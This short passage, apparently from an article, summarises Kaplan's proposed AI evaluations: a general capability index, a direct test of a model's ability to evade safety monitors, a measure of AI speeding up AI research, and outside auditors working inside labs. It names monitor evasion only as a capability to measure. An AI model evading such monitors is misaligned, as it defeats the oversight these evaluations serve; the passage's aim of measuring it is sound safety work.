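Kaplan would track general capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability index is a kind of average, so a large gain in one narrow skill could barely change it. The test of evading monitors instead measures a single dangerous ability directly. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the labs, where they could check results on models that the public cannot use.
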